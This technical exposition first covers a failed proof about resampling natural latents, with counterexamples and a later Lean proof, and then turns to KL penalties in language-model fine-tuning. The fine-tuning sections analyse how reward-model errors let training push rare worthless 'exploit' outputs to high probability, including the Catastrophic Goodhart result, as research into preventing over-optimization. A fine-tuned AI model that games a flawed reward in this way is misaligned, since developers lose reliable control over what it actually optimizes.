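If KL equals 2H², the assumptions bound each of the first two distances by √(ε/2), as a root mean square over X. The third distance has the same bound, because averaging two sets of distributions in the same way cannot increase the average H² between them. The whole path is therefore at most 3√(ε/2) long. Squaring this and multiplying by 2 gives a KL bound of 9ε.

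Wentworth and Lorell also searched numerically for the worst case. The new error reached about four times the sum of the two original errors, or about 8ε, and they expected that a shorter path would eventually reduce the proven factor to 4. Jeremy Gillen was suspicious of the scaling step, commenting that it "feels like magic". One of the authors replied that they found it by trying transformations that move a latent from one set of achievable errors to another. They had already worked out the Hellinger argument, on the principle of trying the second-order case before a general proof.

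### Scaling does not change the probability ratios

Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty, but the proof appeared just before they started, so they studied it instead. They found the flaw after about 20 hours and then spent several days verifying it, as they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026).

The scaling step multiplies the probability of each value of Λ by p in both distributions. The difference between their square roots goes to zero, but so do the square roots themselves, and u stays the same. In terms of y = 1 − √u, an outcome's contribution to the divergence, per unit of its probability, is

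u − 1 − ln u = 2y² + ⅔y³ + …

The first term gives 2H². The second is y/3 times the first, and this fraction depends only on u. If an outcome's probability doubles, 2H² overstates its contribution to the KL divergence by 12%, whether the probability started at one in ten or one in a million. Gillen and Harwood made the same point in the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, using an example in which an outcome's two probabilities shrink by the same factor.

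The proof correctly assumed that KL is smooth around any fixed distribution with positive probabilities. But as p shrinks, the scaled distributions approach the boundary where C has probability 1 and every other value has probability 0. The neighbourhood in which the quadratic approximation is accurate shrinks just as quickly.

We can also show, without a Taylor series, that the step is wrong. Scaling multiplies both KL and H² by p, so the ratio of KL to 2H² is the same for every p. If that ratio approached 1 as p went to 0, it would also have to be 1 at p = 1, for any pair of distributions. But when a coin's probability of heads changes from 0.5 to 0.9, KL(old‖new) is 0.511 and 2H² is 0.422.

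One of the proof's authors at first doubted that the flaw was fatal, because every term in the expansion is multiplied by the outcome's probability, so the third-order term goes to zero. The absolute error does go to zero, but the proof needed a small relative error. After checking the code and the mathematics, the author conceded that the approximation requires Q/P to be close to 1, "which our scaling-down construction does not provide". The author then estimated a more than 80% chance that a large part of their theory had a fundamental and fatal flaw.

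### A counterexample with one rare event

The invalid step leaves open whether the claim itself is true. A small example shows that it is false. Let X₁, X₂ and Λ each be 0 or 1, and let t be a small probability:

| X₁ | X₂ | Probability | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| 1 | 1 | ½ − t | always 1 |
| 1 | 0 | t | always 1 |

Here X₁ gives all the available information about Λ, so ε₁ is zero. X₂ gives almost all of it and is misleading only in the rare third case, where it implies a fair coin although Λ is certain to be 1. This makes ε₂ about t ln 2, or 0.693t.

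Resampling from X₂ makes Λ′ a fair coin in the third case. As a result, X₁ = 1 no longer guarantees that Λ′ = 1, because Λ′ is now 0 with probability about t, or ½ if X₂ is also known to be 0. The information that X₂ adds about Λ′ is about t(½ ln(1/t) − 0.193), and its ratio to ε₂ grows without limit as t approaches 0.

| t | Larger original error | Error after resampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
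| 10⁻³ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 4.7 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.7 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 14.7 |
| 10⁻¹² | 6.9 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 19.7 |

The ratio exceeds 9 when t is below about 2.6 in a million. The theorem assumed that every combination of values has positive probability, but some combinations in this table have zero probability. Giving them a small enough positive probability makes the change in the errors arbitrarily small.

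Almost all of the new error comes from the outcome X₁ = 1, X₂ = 0, Λ′ = 0. At t = 10⁻⁶, its probability is t/2, but it is 500,000 times less likely under the version in which Λ′ depends only on X₁. The outcome contributes 12.1 × t/2 to the exact KL, but only 2 × t/2 to the square-root quadratic approximation. When measured by H² instead of KL, the redundancy error less than doubles for every t in the table.

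### The counterexamples in the thread

Gillen and Harwood's first counterexample had a ratio above 10. They and the proof's authors then looked for stronger ones, and one of them turned out to have no limit. It assigns probabilities to all eight combinations of three bits, using the values a (twice), b, rb, c (three times) and d. With b = 10c, the new error divided by the sum of the original errors tends to

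5(r + 1)/11 as c → 0

Plain-text copies of the discussion can lose the fraction bar and print "5(r+111)", so the formula is worth checking. One assignment of joint probabilities that produces the limit gives a to each value of Λ when X₁ = X₂ = 0, and d to the case where all three variables are 1. When X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0, it gives b to Λ = 0 and rb to Λ = 1. The three remaining combinations each have probability c.

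For small c, the terms that contain ln(1/c) dominate. The original errors total about (b + c) ln(1/c). Resampling makes Λ′ a fair coin when X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0. This event has probability (r + 1)b, so the new error is about ½(r + 1)b ln(1/c). The ratio of the new error to the original total is about (r + 1)b / (2(b + c)), and setting b = 10c gives 5(r + 1)/11. Since r can be any positive number, no constant factor can replace the 9.

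The ratio approaches its limit very slowly when r is large. The code in the thread sets r to 20 million and c to 10⁻⁹¹. For that r, the limit is about 9 million, but the assignment above gives a ratio of about 137. The logarithm of 1/c is only about 210, so it doesn't yet outweigh terms proportional to r.

Both teams at first mistook real counterexamples for numerical error because the probabilities were so small. Ordinary floating-point numbers carry about 16 significant digits, so a computer that adds 10⁻⁹¹ to 1 gets exactly 1. Wentworth and Lorell had found similar cases in their searches, with nearly all the probability on one outcome, and had dismissed them. When Gillen and Harwood found the flaw, one of them spent a full day looking for a bug in the code before reconsidering. They then switched to SymPy, which can calculate with as many digits as needed, and later to Mathematica, after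 finding that SymPy sometimes lost precision without warning.

In the three-row example, Λ satisfies redundancy almost perfectly but not mediation. Even when Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ still share about 0.48 nats of information, so Λ isn't a natural latent. Gillen and Harwood also reported a case that takes mediation into account, in which the new error is more than 9.77 times the largest of the three original errors, or 3.39 times their sum. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier searches had suggested that the new error was at most about equal to that sum.

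### What the failure affected

The existence proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* resampled a latent so that it satisfied one redundancy condition exactly. It then took the best latent that was at least as good on all the conditions, and showed that merging some of its values produced a deterministic latent. An author of the proof called the resampling step "load bearing", because the best latents don't always have the necessary structure without it. The authors had expected to build almost all their later work on the theorem, but they couldn't repair the proof.

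Gillen and Harwood's counterexamples ruled out only one way of constructing the deterministic latent and did not disprove the existence theorem. The goals of the repair attempts were therefore to find a resampling result that is true and to prove the existence theorem another way.

### Resampling results that do hold

The last step of the failed proof is valid if the assumptions and conclusion use H² from the start. The triangle inequality and the averaging argument hold for changes of any size, so the average H² error after resampling is at most nine times the larger of the two original errors.

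A version for KL also holds, but it bounds a different quantity. Let P be the original joint distribution and S the one after resampling from X₂. Let R be the result of resampling a second time, from X₁. The false theorem concerned KL(S‖R). In the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, the proof's authors, with help from a language model, proved that

KL(P‖R) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂

The proof compares R with another distribution, Q, in which Λ depends only on X₁ and has the same distribution given X₁ as in P. KL(P‖R) splits exactly into KL(P‖Q), which is ε₁, and KL(Q‖R). KL(Q‖R) compares the same two distributions as ε₂, but after each has been averaged over X₂. This averaging cannot increase KL, so KL(Q‖R) is at most ε₂.

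In the three-row example at t = 10⁻⁶, KL(P‖R) is about 0.5t, below the bound of 0.693t, but KL(S‖R) is 6.7t. The original distribution P never produces Λ = 0 when X₁ = 1, so KL(P‖R) gives no weight to that outcome, which R makes far too unlikely. The resampled distribution S produces it with probability t/2. A reader's comment on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* gives the same general explanation, that the assumptions average over one distribution and the conclusion over another. A numerical search also found counterexamples to the conjecture that KL errors would add up in this way for much more general sets of conditions.

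*Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, which Lorell published in October 2025, recovers the original kind of result by replacing KL with the Jensen–Shannon divergence throughout. Because the square root of that divergence satisfies the triangle inequality, the proof can follow a path between distributions as before, without approximating anything. If ε₁, ε₂ and ε_med are now the Jensen–Shannon errors for redundancy and mediation, then resampling from X₂ gives

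new redundancy error ≤ (2√ε₂ + √ε₁)²

new mediation error ≤ (2√ε₂ + √ε_med)²

Both are at most 5(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε_med). If both original redundancy errors equal ε, the first bound is 9ε, the same as in the failed theorem. In the three-row example, the Jensen–Shannon error grows by a factor of only about 1.8, however small t is.

Lorell was unsure whether to adopt the new measure everywhere. One reader argued for KL because it measures how much worse prediction and compression are with the wrong model, and the theory assumes that minds prefer models that predict and compress data well.

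### The search for another existence proof

Gillen and Harwood returned to the original conjecture, which uses KL errors, and compared the best stochastic latent with the best deterministic one for many pairs of observables. They scored each latent by the sum of its errors. For two binary observables, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the best deterministic score was at most about 1.82 times the best stochastic score. Searches over observables with three values each gave ratios of around 1.79, except for a few larger ones caused by optimizer failures.

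A deterministic latent with limited error is easy to find. A constant latent satisfies redundancy perfectly, and its mediation error is the mutual information between X₁ and X₂. A latent that copies X₁ satisfies mediation perfectly and has only one redundancy error, the conditional entropy of X₁ given X₂. If it copies X₂ instead, the error is the conditional entropy of X₂ given X₁. In many of Gillen and Harwood's numerical examples, no other deterministic latent did noticeably better than the best of these three.

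They hoped to prove the theorem by showing that every stochastic latent has an error of at least some fixed fraction of that smallest quantity. A reader pointed out that this is impossible. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are random strings of 2k bits that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared half is a deterministic latent with zero error, but the constant latent and the two copies each have an error of k bits.

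### The Lean proof

In August 2026, Lorell published a proof of the existence theorem, after about a month of work with large language models. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The theorem is that, for some universal constant K, any two observables with finitely many values have a deterministic latent whose total error is at most K times that of any stochastic latent. Both totals include the mediation error and two redundancy errors. For the deterministic latent, the redundancy errors are its entropies given X₁ alone and given X₂ alone.

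Lorell's proof gives K = 1771. Later Lean proofs reduced this to 698 and then to 96, and a separate result shows that K must be at least about 1.95, slightly above the ratios Gillen and Harwood found. Another researcher, who had independently written the conjecture in Lean, confirmed that the proof also establishes that version. A further Lean proof extends the theorem to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on their number.

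The original resampling claim is still false for KL, whatever constant is used. The new theorem guarantees that a good deterministic latent exists, but that latent need not come from resampling.

The theorem's use of a total error matters because a stronger version that bounds the errors separately is false. One researcher wanted the deterministic latent to have no more mediation error than the stochastic one, and redundancy errors at most a constant multiple of the stochastic latent's. A counterexample uses the same mixture with a constant as the failed proof. Let X₁ be a fair bit and X₂ a copy of it that is sometimes wrong. Let Λ equal X₁ with probability 1/10 and a constant otherwise.

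Λ has a tenth of the redundancy error of a full copy and nine tenths of the mediation error of a constant latent. The constant latent has too much mediation error to qualify, and any other deterministic latent has at least the redundancy error of a full copy, which is ten times that of Λ. Lowering the probability of copying below 1/10 can make this factor arbitrarily large. Under the total-error version, the constant latent is acceptable because its total error is at most 10/9 that of Λ.

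## KL penalties in fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a language model by rewarding the outputs they want. Training starts from a reference model, P, and produces a tuned model, Q, that earns more reward. The reward comes either from a program that checks answers or from a reward model, a network that has learned to predict which of two outputs people prefer. Reward models make mistakes, so the objective usually includes a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model:

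average reward under Q − β · KL(new‖old)

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty KL(Q‖P), where P is the original model's output distribution and Q is the fine-tuned model's. Replacing KL(Q‖P) with its quadratic approximation can greatly change the optimal Q, especially the probabilities it assigns to outputs that P rarely produces.

### Exponential and linear multipliers

Let r(x) be the reward for output x, and define

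Q\*(x) = P(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of P(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all outputs. Solving this for r(x) and substituting it into the objective gives, for any Q,

objective = β ln Z − β · KL(Q‖Q\*)

Z doesn't depend on Q, and the KL term is zero only when Q equals Q\*, so Q\* is the best model. Its probabilities are the old ones multiplied by exp(r/β) and renormalized. Yu and colleagues use this solution as a training target. For any two outputs to the same prompt, the log-ratios ln u should differ by the difference in reward divided by β, and their method adjusts the model according to the remaining gap.

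In probability coordinates, the quadratic penalty is β · χ²/2. At the best Q, shifting a little probability from one output to another must leave the objective unchanged, so r(x) − β(u − 1) has the same value for every output. This gives

u = 1 + (r(x) − r̄)/β

where r̄ is the average reward under P. The multiplier is now linear in the reward. If the formula gives some outputs a negative ratio, their probability becomes zero and the constant r̄ changes to keep the total at 1.

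Suppose a one-in-a-million output has reward 1, every other output has reward 0, and the penalty coefficient β is 0.1. Under the KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the output's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so its probability reaches 2.2%. Under the quadratic approximation, the optimal policy multiplies its probability by 11, to 0.0011%.

| β | Probability with the KL penalty | Probability with the quadratic penalty |
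|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00011% | 0.00011% |
| 1 | 0.00027% | 0.00020% |
| 0.2 | 0.015% | 0.0006% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.0011% |
| 0.07 | 62% | 0.0015% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 0.0021% |

The two penalties agree when differences in reward are much smaller than β, because every probability ratio then stays near 1. When β is smaller, the KL result is very sensitive to it, and halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 makes an occasional output almost certain. Under the quadratic penalty, β would have to be about two millionths for the output to reach a probability of one half.

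The quadratic penalty is so restrictive because it grows with the square of the ratio. Raising the output's probability to 2.2% adds 0.022 to the reward. The KL penalty for this change is 0.019, but the quadratic penalty would be 23. A penalty built from the logit quadratic, by contrast, is too weak. It would be less than 0.0001 even if the output were almost certain, so the best model would produce that output nearly every time.

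### Rare correct answers and rare exploits

If the rare output is the correct answer to a hard problem, the KL penalty is clearly better. It allows the model to be right 2.2% of the time, about 2,000 times as often as the quadratic penalty does. But if the output is worthless and the reward model mistakenly scores it as 1, the KL penalty allows the model to produce this exploit 2.2% of the time. Under either penalty, the two cases give the same result because the new probabilities depend only on the reward and the old probabilities.

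Larger reward errors have a disproportionate effect under the KL penalty. If the reward model scores the worthless output 1.5 instead of 1, the output's probability rises from 2.2% to 77% under the KL penalty, but only from 0.0011% to 0.0016% under the quadratic penalty. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating diffusion models, describes the same effect for a pair of outputs. Their relative odds are multiplied by the exponential of the reward difference divided by β, so when the reward model ranks the worse output higher, fine-tuning shifts the odds towards it.

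*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) derives an exact formula for how much true reward a model loses by optimizing a faulty reward. The error enters the formula as exp(error/β). The paper also proves that averaging n reward models shrinks the loss toward zero at a rate of 1/√n if their errors are independent and average to zero. Averaging does not remove errors that the reward models share. The constant in the proof can be huge when β is small, with a worst-case value of nearly 5 billion for rewards up to 1 and β = 0.1.

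These probabilities describe the best possible Q, which training may not reach. Reinforcement learning uses only outputs that the model samples, and a one-in-a-million output takes a million samples on average to appear once. Training can still reach the best Q gradually if partial versions of the output also earn some reward, whether the output is a correct answer or an exploit.

### The square-root rule

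In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied what happens when a language model is optimized too strongly against a reward model. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models to imitate it. As the language model moved away from its reference, the gold reward at first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(new‖old), then levelled off or fell. Researchers have since used the square root as a general rule for how much reward a given amount of KL can produce.

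The rule follows from the quadratic approximation. For a large β, the ratio u is close to 1 + (r − r̄)/β, so the average reward rises by variance/β, where the variance is that of the reward under P. The KL divergence is about variance/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

gain ≈ √(2 · variance · KL(new‖old))

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove an exact replacement for the best model Q\*:

gain = β · [KL(new‖old) + KL(old‖new)]

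The proof takes one line. The sum of the two divergences is Σ (Q − P) · ln u, and at the optimum ln u is r/β plus a constant. The paper also shows that when the reward is normally distributed under P, the two divergences are equal and the square-root rule is exact at any distance.

The rule fails badly when the probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, which is the optimal change for a reward of 1 when β is 0.108. The variance of the reward under P is only 0.000001, so the rule predicts a gain of 0.0004. The exact formula gives the true gain of 0.01, which is 25 times larger. Replacing KL(new‖old) in the rule with the probability quadratic, 49.99, also gives 0.01, so the error comes entirely from using KL in place of the quadratic.

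Replacing the variance in the rule with a constant that also accounts for rare high rewards gives a valid upper bound on the gain. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that such bounds depend on how quickly the probability of extreme rewards falls off under the reference model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality alone gives a bound of √(KL/2), which is 0.20 in this example. The smallest constant that works for this reward is about 0.036, or 36,000 times the variance, and it gives a bound of 0.077.

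*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) extends the rule to account for the amount of training data. It assumes the rewards of different outputs are independent draws from a normal distribution. The gain is then at most proportional to the square root of the KL budget or of ln M, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. A developer should therefore let the KL budget grow only as fast as ln M.

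To test the dependence on data, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and trained much smaller reward models on the labels. For the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, the best gold reward followed √(ln M) with an R² of 0.992. A fit to ln M was almost as good, at 0.990, so this run does not distinguish between them. It does rule out growth in proportion to √M or M, for which R² was only 0.803 and 0.571.

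This test provides little evidence about rare outputs. Aouad and colleagues sampled 8,192 outputs per prompt and either picked the best of N or reweighted the sample by exp(r/β), rather than training a language model against the rewards. A one-in-a-million output has less than a 1% chance of appearing in such a sample, and choosing the best of N can multiply an output's probability by at most N.

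Monteiro Paes and colleagues also reweight samples from the reference model to estimate the best achievable gain. In their tests on summarization and safety, a thousand samples per prompt were usually enough, although convergence was slower for small β. Best-of-N sampling came close to the estimated limit, while PPO and GRPO (two common reinforcement-learning algorithms) and DPO (which trains directly on human comparisons) stayed well below it.

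The estimated limit can itself be wrong if rare outputs matter. In the example with β of 0.1, the true gain is 0.022. Ten thousand samples have a 99% chance of missing the rare output, in which case the estimated gain is 0. If the output appears once, its large weight raises the estimate to 0.69.

### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

Rewards without an upper limit can cause a more extreme failure. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a threshold t falls more slowly than any exponential in t, as a power law does. Z, the average of exp(r/β), is then infinite for every β, so the KL-penalized objective has no maximum.

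*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some model has an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL(new‖old) arbitrarily close to zero. The construction raises the total probability of outputs with reward above t to c/t, for a chosen constant c. These outputs then add at least c to the average reward. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/p), where p is their old total probability. For a heavy-tailed reward, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

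For example, if the old probability of a reward above t is 1/t³ and c is 10, the average reward rises by about 15 in every row of this table.

| Threshold t | Old probability | New probability | KL(new‖old) | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 0.15 | 50,000 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.00029 | 5 × 10⁷ |
| 1 billion | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁰ |

The amount of probability moved shrinks from row to row, but the old probability shrinks much faster. KL therefore goes to zero while its quadratic approximation goes to infinity.

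A quadratic penalty prevents this failure if the reward has finite variance, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the gain to √(χ² · variance). It gives no protection if the variance is infinite. With a tail of 1/t^1.5 instead of 1/t³, for example, the average reward under the reference model is still finite, but the quadratic penalty also goes to zero as t grows.

Kwa and colleagues show that the higher reward can be worthless. They write the measured reward as true utility plus an error, and prove that a light-tailed quantity can change only slightly when KL is small. So if the utility is light-tailed and the error makes the reward heavy-tailed, the measured reward can grow without limit while the utility gets no better than under the reference model. The result carries over to language models if each token only extends the text and the reward depends only on the finished text,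 and both assumptions fit language models well. The error and the utility don't have to be independent.

They also prove a more hopeful result. If the error and the utility are both light-tailed and independent, and the utility has no upper limit, then lowering β makes the utility of the best model grow without limit. Independence is essential here. In a counterexample, the utility is a standard normal variable. The error averages zero at every level of utility, but it varies only when utility is between −1 and 1. Selecting for ever higher measured reward then favours outputs with large errors, and the average utility never grows large. (It approaches 1, not 0 as the paper states.)

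A reward model with a limited input length has finitely many possible inputs, so its rewards have a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed. The theorem still matters in practice if rewards look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach. Kwa and colleagues looked for such tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Rewards for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed. Rewards for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were light-tailed for the smaller reward model and ambiguous for the larger one.

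Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched for inputs with very high rewards. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and the chat model's log-probability for it was about −1,340. Producing this text 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This is good evidence that these reward models don't allow the kind of exploit in the theorem, which greatly increases reward with little KL divergence, though the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

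The theorem also shows only that such models exist, not that training finds them. In the second row of the table, the outputs that earn the reward start with a total probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so ordinary sampling would practically never produce one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both reward and KL grow during training. They add that capping the reward prevents the problem but can distort the goal when the true stakes are heavy-tailed, as in stock trading.

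*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence of order α above 1. The best model then multiplies the old probabilities by a power of the reward rather than an exponential of it. At α = 2 that power is 1, as with the quadratic penalty. The paper proves that the reward is bounded when the divergence has a fixed limit. The proof covers tails heavier than exponential, as long as they fall faster than any power law.

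### Chi-square regularization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, make the case for using the quadratic as a penalty in its own right. They study training from a fixed set of human comparisons between outputs of the reference model. A reward model trained on such data is accurate on average for the reference model's outputs, but it may be inaccurate for the tuned model's. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again gives a limit:

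average error under Q ≤ √(1 + χ²) · root-mean-square error under P

The chi-square divergence therefore measures how far one can trust the reward model. In the example where a reward model wrongly gives a one-in-a-million output a reward of 1, its root-mean-square error under P is only 0.001. After the KL-penalized model raises that output's probability to 2.2%, χ² is about 464 and the bound on the average error is 0.0216. This matches the actual average error, so the bound is tight in the case where the KL penalty is weakest.

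Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, penalizes the sum of KL(new‖old) and χ²/2, because the chi-square penalty alone can reduce an output's probability to zero. Suppose half of the reference model's outputs have reward 1 and the other half have reward 0. With β at 0.1, the chi-square penalty alone reduces the second half's probability to zero, whereas the KL penalty alone leaves it at 0.0045%. In the combined penalty, the KL part keeps every probability positive and the chi-square part discourages large increases. Up to constant factors, the ratio of new to old probability lies between exp(−R/β) and 1 + R/β, where R is the largest reward. In the one-in-a-million example, the combined penalty lets the output become 8.8 times as likely.

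χPO is a small change to DPO. DPO treats β ln u as the reward and fits it to the human comparisons, without training a separate reward model. χPO uses β(u + ln u) instead, with limits on extreme values.

One example shows how a KL penalty alone can fail. A safe response has probability one half and true reward one half. A good response and a bad one each have probability one in a million, with true rewards of 1 and 0. All other responses have reward 0. With 500,000 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the learner may then swap their rewards. If it does, a model trained with a KL penalty at β = 0.035 gives the bad response 76% of the time. A model trained with the combined penalty at the same β gives it 0.0014% of the time and gives the safe response in almost every other case. Raising β to 0.1 would fix the KL penalty in this example,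 but in a more elaborate one KL alone fails for every β.

χPO is theoretically guaranteed to come close to any target model, given a number of preference comparisons proportional to 1 + χ², where χ² is the target's chi-squared divergence from the reference model. For methods such as DPO, the number needed depends on the largest such divergence among all the models that training could have produced.

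This protection requires many more comparisons when the correct answer is rare. If a model always gives an answer that the reference model gives one time in a million, 1 + χ² is one million, and the guarantee requires a million times as many comparisons as for a model close to the reference. The guarantee also assumes that preferences follow a standard formula based on reward differences and that the model can represent the ideal solution. The constant in the guarantee grows exponentially with the largest reward, and the best β depends on quantities that the developer doesn't know. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve the same kind of guarantee for human preferences that no reward function can describe.

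They compared the two methods on summarizing Reddit posts with a one-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, in the top row, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error. χPO does much better when β is too small or training runs too long, partly because the same β gives a stronger penalty in χPO. χPO also kept the model closer to the reference. The experiment is therefore evidence that χPO is less sensitive to poor settings, but not that it outperforms a well-tuned DPO.

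### The estimators k1, k2 and k3

A language model has far too many possible outputs to calculate KL exactly, so training estimates it from samples. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimators for KL(new‖old). Each one averages a function of the probability ratio u over samples from the new model:

k1 = ln u

k2 = ½ (ln u)²

k3 = 1/u − 1 + ln u

The averages of k1 and k3 are exactly KL(new‖old), because the average of 1/u under Q is 1. k2 is the quadratic in the log-ratio, weighted by the new probabilities, so its average is approximate. Schulman tested them on two normal distributions. At a true KL of 0.005, k2 was off by 0.2%, but at 0.5 it was 25% too high. k1 is noisy for small changes because it is negative for about half of the samples. At a KL of 0.005, its standard deviation was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.4 times for k2 and k3. At a KL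 of 0.5, k3 also varied slightly less than k2, and Schulman concluded that k3 seemed strictly better than k2.

For tokens whose probability falls by a large factor, however, k3 is much noisier than k2.

| Ratio u | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 42.4 | 8.21 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| 1.1 | 0.095 | 0.0045 | 0.0044 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 2.65 | 6.70 |
| 0.0001 | −9.21 | 42.4 | 9,990 |

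When an output rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, k1 and k3 behave similarly, but the average of k2 is 0.424, about five times the true KL. When the output falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, the average of k2 is about 100 times too small. The average of k3 is still correct, at 0.0100, but almost all of it comes from the one sample in a million that contains the output, where k3 is 9,990. On every other sample, k3 is 0.00005, while k1 is 0.01005, very close to the true KL. The standard deviation of k1 is about a thousand times smaller than that of k3.

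*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that k3 estimates and their gradients had occasional extreme spikes that derailed training, while k2 stayed smooth. Diffusion language models can only estimate the probability of a text, and k3 magnifies errors in that estimate exponentially.

### Gradients of the estimators

Training uses the gradient of the penalty, and an estimator with the right average can have the wrong gradient. The probability of drawing each sample also depends on the model's parameters, and software that differentiates only the formula misses this. Developers either subtract the estimate from the reward, treating it as a fixed number, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, analyse both options for k1 and k3, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026)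 covers k2. For a single token sampled from the current model, the average gradients are:

| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Result in Shah and colleagues' training runs |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | that of KL(new‖old) | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | zero | Often unstable |
| k2 in the loss | that of KL(new‖old) | Not tested |
| k3 in the reward | that of KL(new‖old) minus that of KL(old‖new) | Collapse |
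| k3 in the loss | that of KL(old‖new) | Stable |

Although k2 is a biased estimate of the KL divergence, its gradient is correct on average. The derivative of ½(ln u)² is ln u times the gradient of the log-probability, and this product averages to exactly the gradient of KL(new‖old). For this reason, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2.

Putting k3 in the reward is a poor choice even close to the reference model. The expected gradient of the penalty is then the gradient of KL(new‖old) minus the gradient of KL(old‖new). The two divergences agree to second order, so near the reference model these gradients nearly cancel and almost no penalty remains. Farther away, the subtracted term pushes KL(old‖new) up. If a token has become 10,000 times rarer and the model samples it, k3 subtracts nearly 10,000β from its reward, which makes the token rarer still.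 k1 would add 9.2β and help it recover.

GRPO popularized putting k3 in the loss. Near the reference model, this works much like the intended penalty, but it is much weaker against large increases in the probability of rare tokens. At β = 0.1, the one-in-a-million output with reward 1 reaches a probability of 90% with a penalty of β · KL(old‖new), compared with 2.2% under the intended penalty. This is because KL(old‖new) penalizes the probability that other outputs lose, and almost ignores the rise itself.

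Shah and colleagues compared the two stable options by training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems. Both options worked, but k1 in the reward gave better results than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored 6% higher on mathematics tests, in relative terms, and 19% higher on college science questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. The experiments didn't track individual rare tokens, so they don't show how much of the difference those tokens caused.

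### Keeping or dropping the penalty

Most published methods still limit KL in some way. Shah and colleagues call the penalty ubiquitous in reinforcement learning for language models, and Aouad and colleagues describe a fixed KL budget as the consensus recipe against over-optimizing a reward model. How much a penalty helps depends on how reliable the reward is and how training collects samples.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that models trained on an ordinary learned reward model performed much better with a KL penalty than without one. It also found that fine-tuning the reward model to give low scores to unfamiliar outputs made the penalty unnecessary.

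Shah and colleagues based their mathematics rewards on checks of final answers, which leaves less room for exploits. In their runs with fresh samples, smaller values of β performed better with both stable options. The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where the model learns from samples that its older versions produced. Training without a penalty became unstable in that setting, and a small β of 0.005 was enough to prevent this with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. They note that regularly replacing the reference model with a more recent one can close the remaining performance gap between training with and without the penalty.

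## Trust-region methods

A KL penalty measures how far a model has moved from a fixed reference. Trust-region methods instead limit the size of each update, measured from the model that generated the latest batch of samples. Here, that model supplies the old distribution P, and the updated model supplies Q. In reinforcement learning terms, each model is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of every action in every state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

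### The policy-improvement bound

Suppose a developer has sampled responses from the old policy and wants to know how much reward a changed policy would earn. The exact method weights each old response by its new probability divided by its old one. This weight is the product of the ratios u of all the response's tokens, and for long responses it varies so much that the estimate becomes very noisy. Trust-region methods use a simpler estimate, which adds up the tokens' separate effects:

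estimated gain = average over old responses of reward · Σ (u_t − 1)

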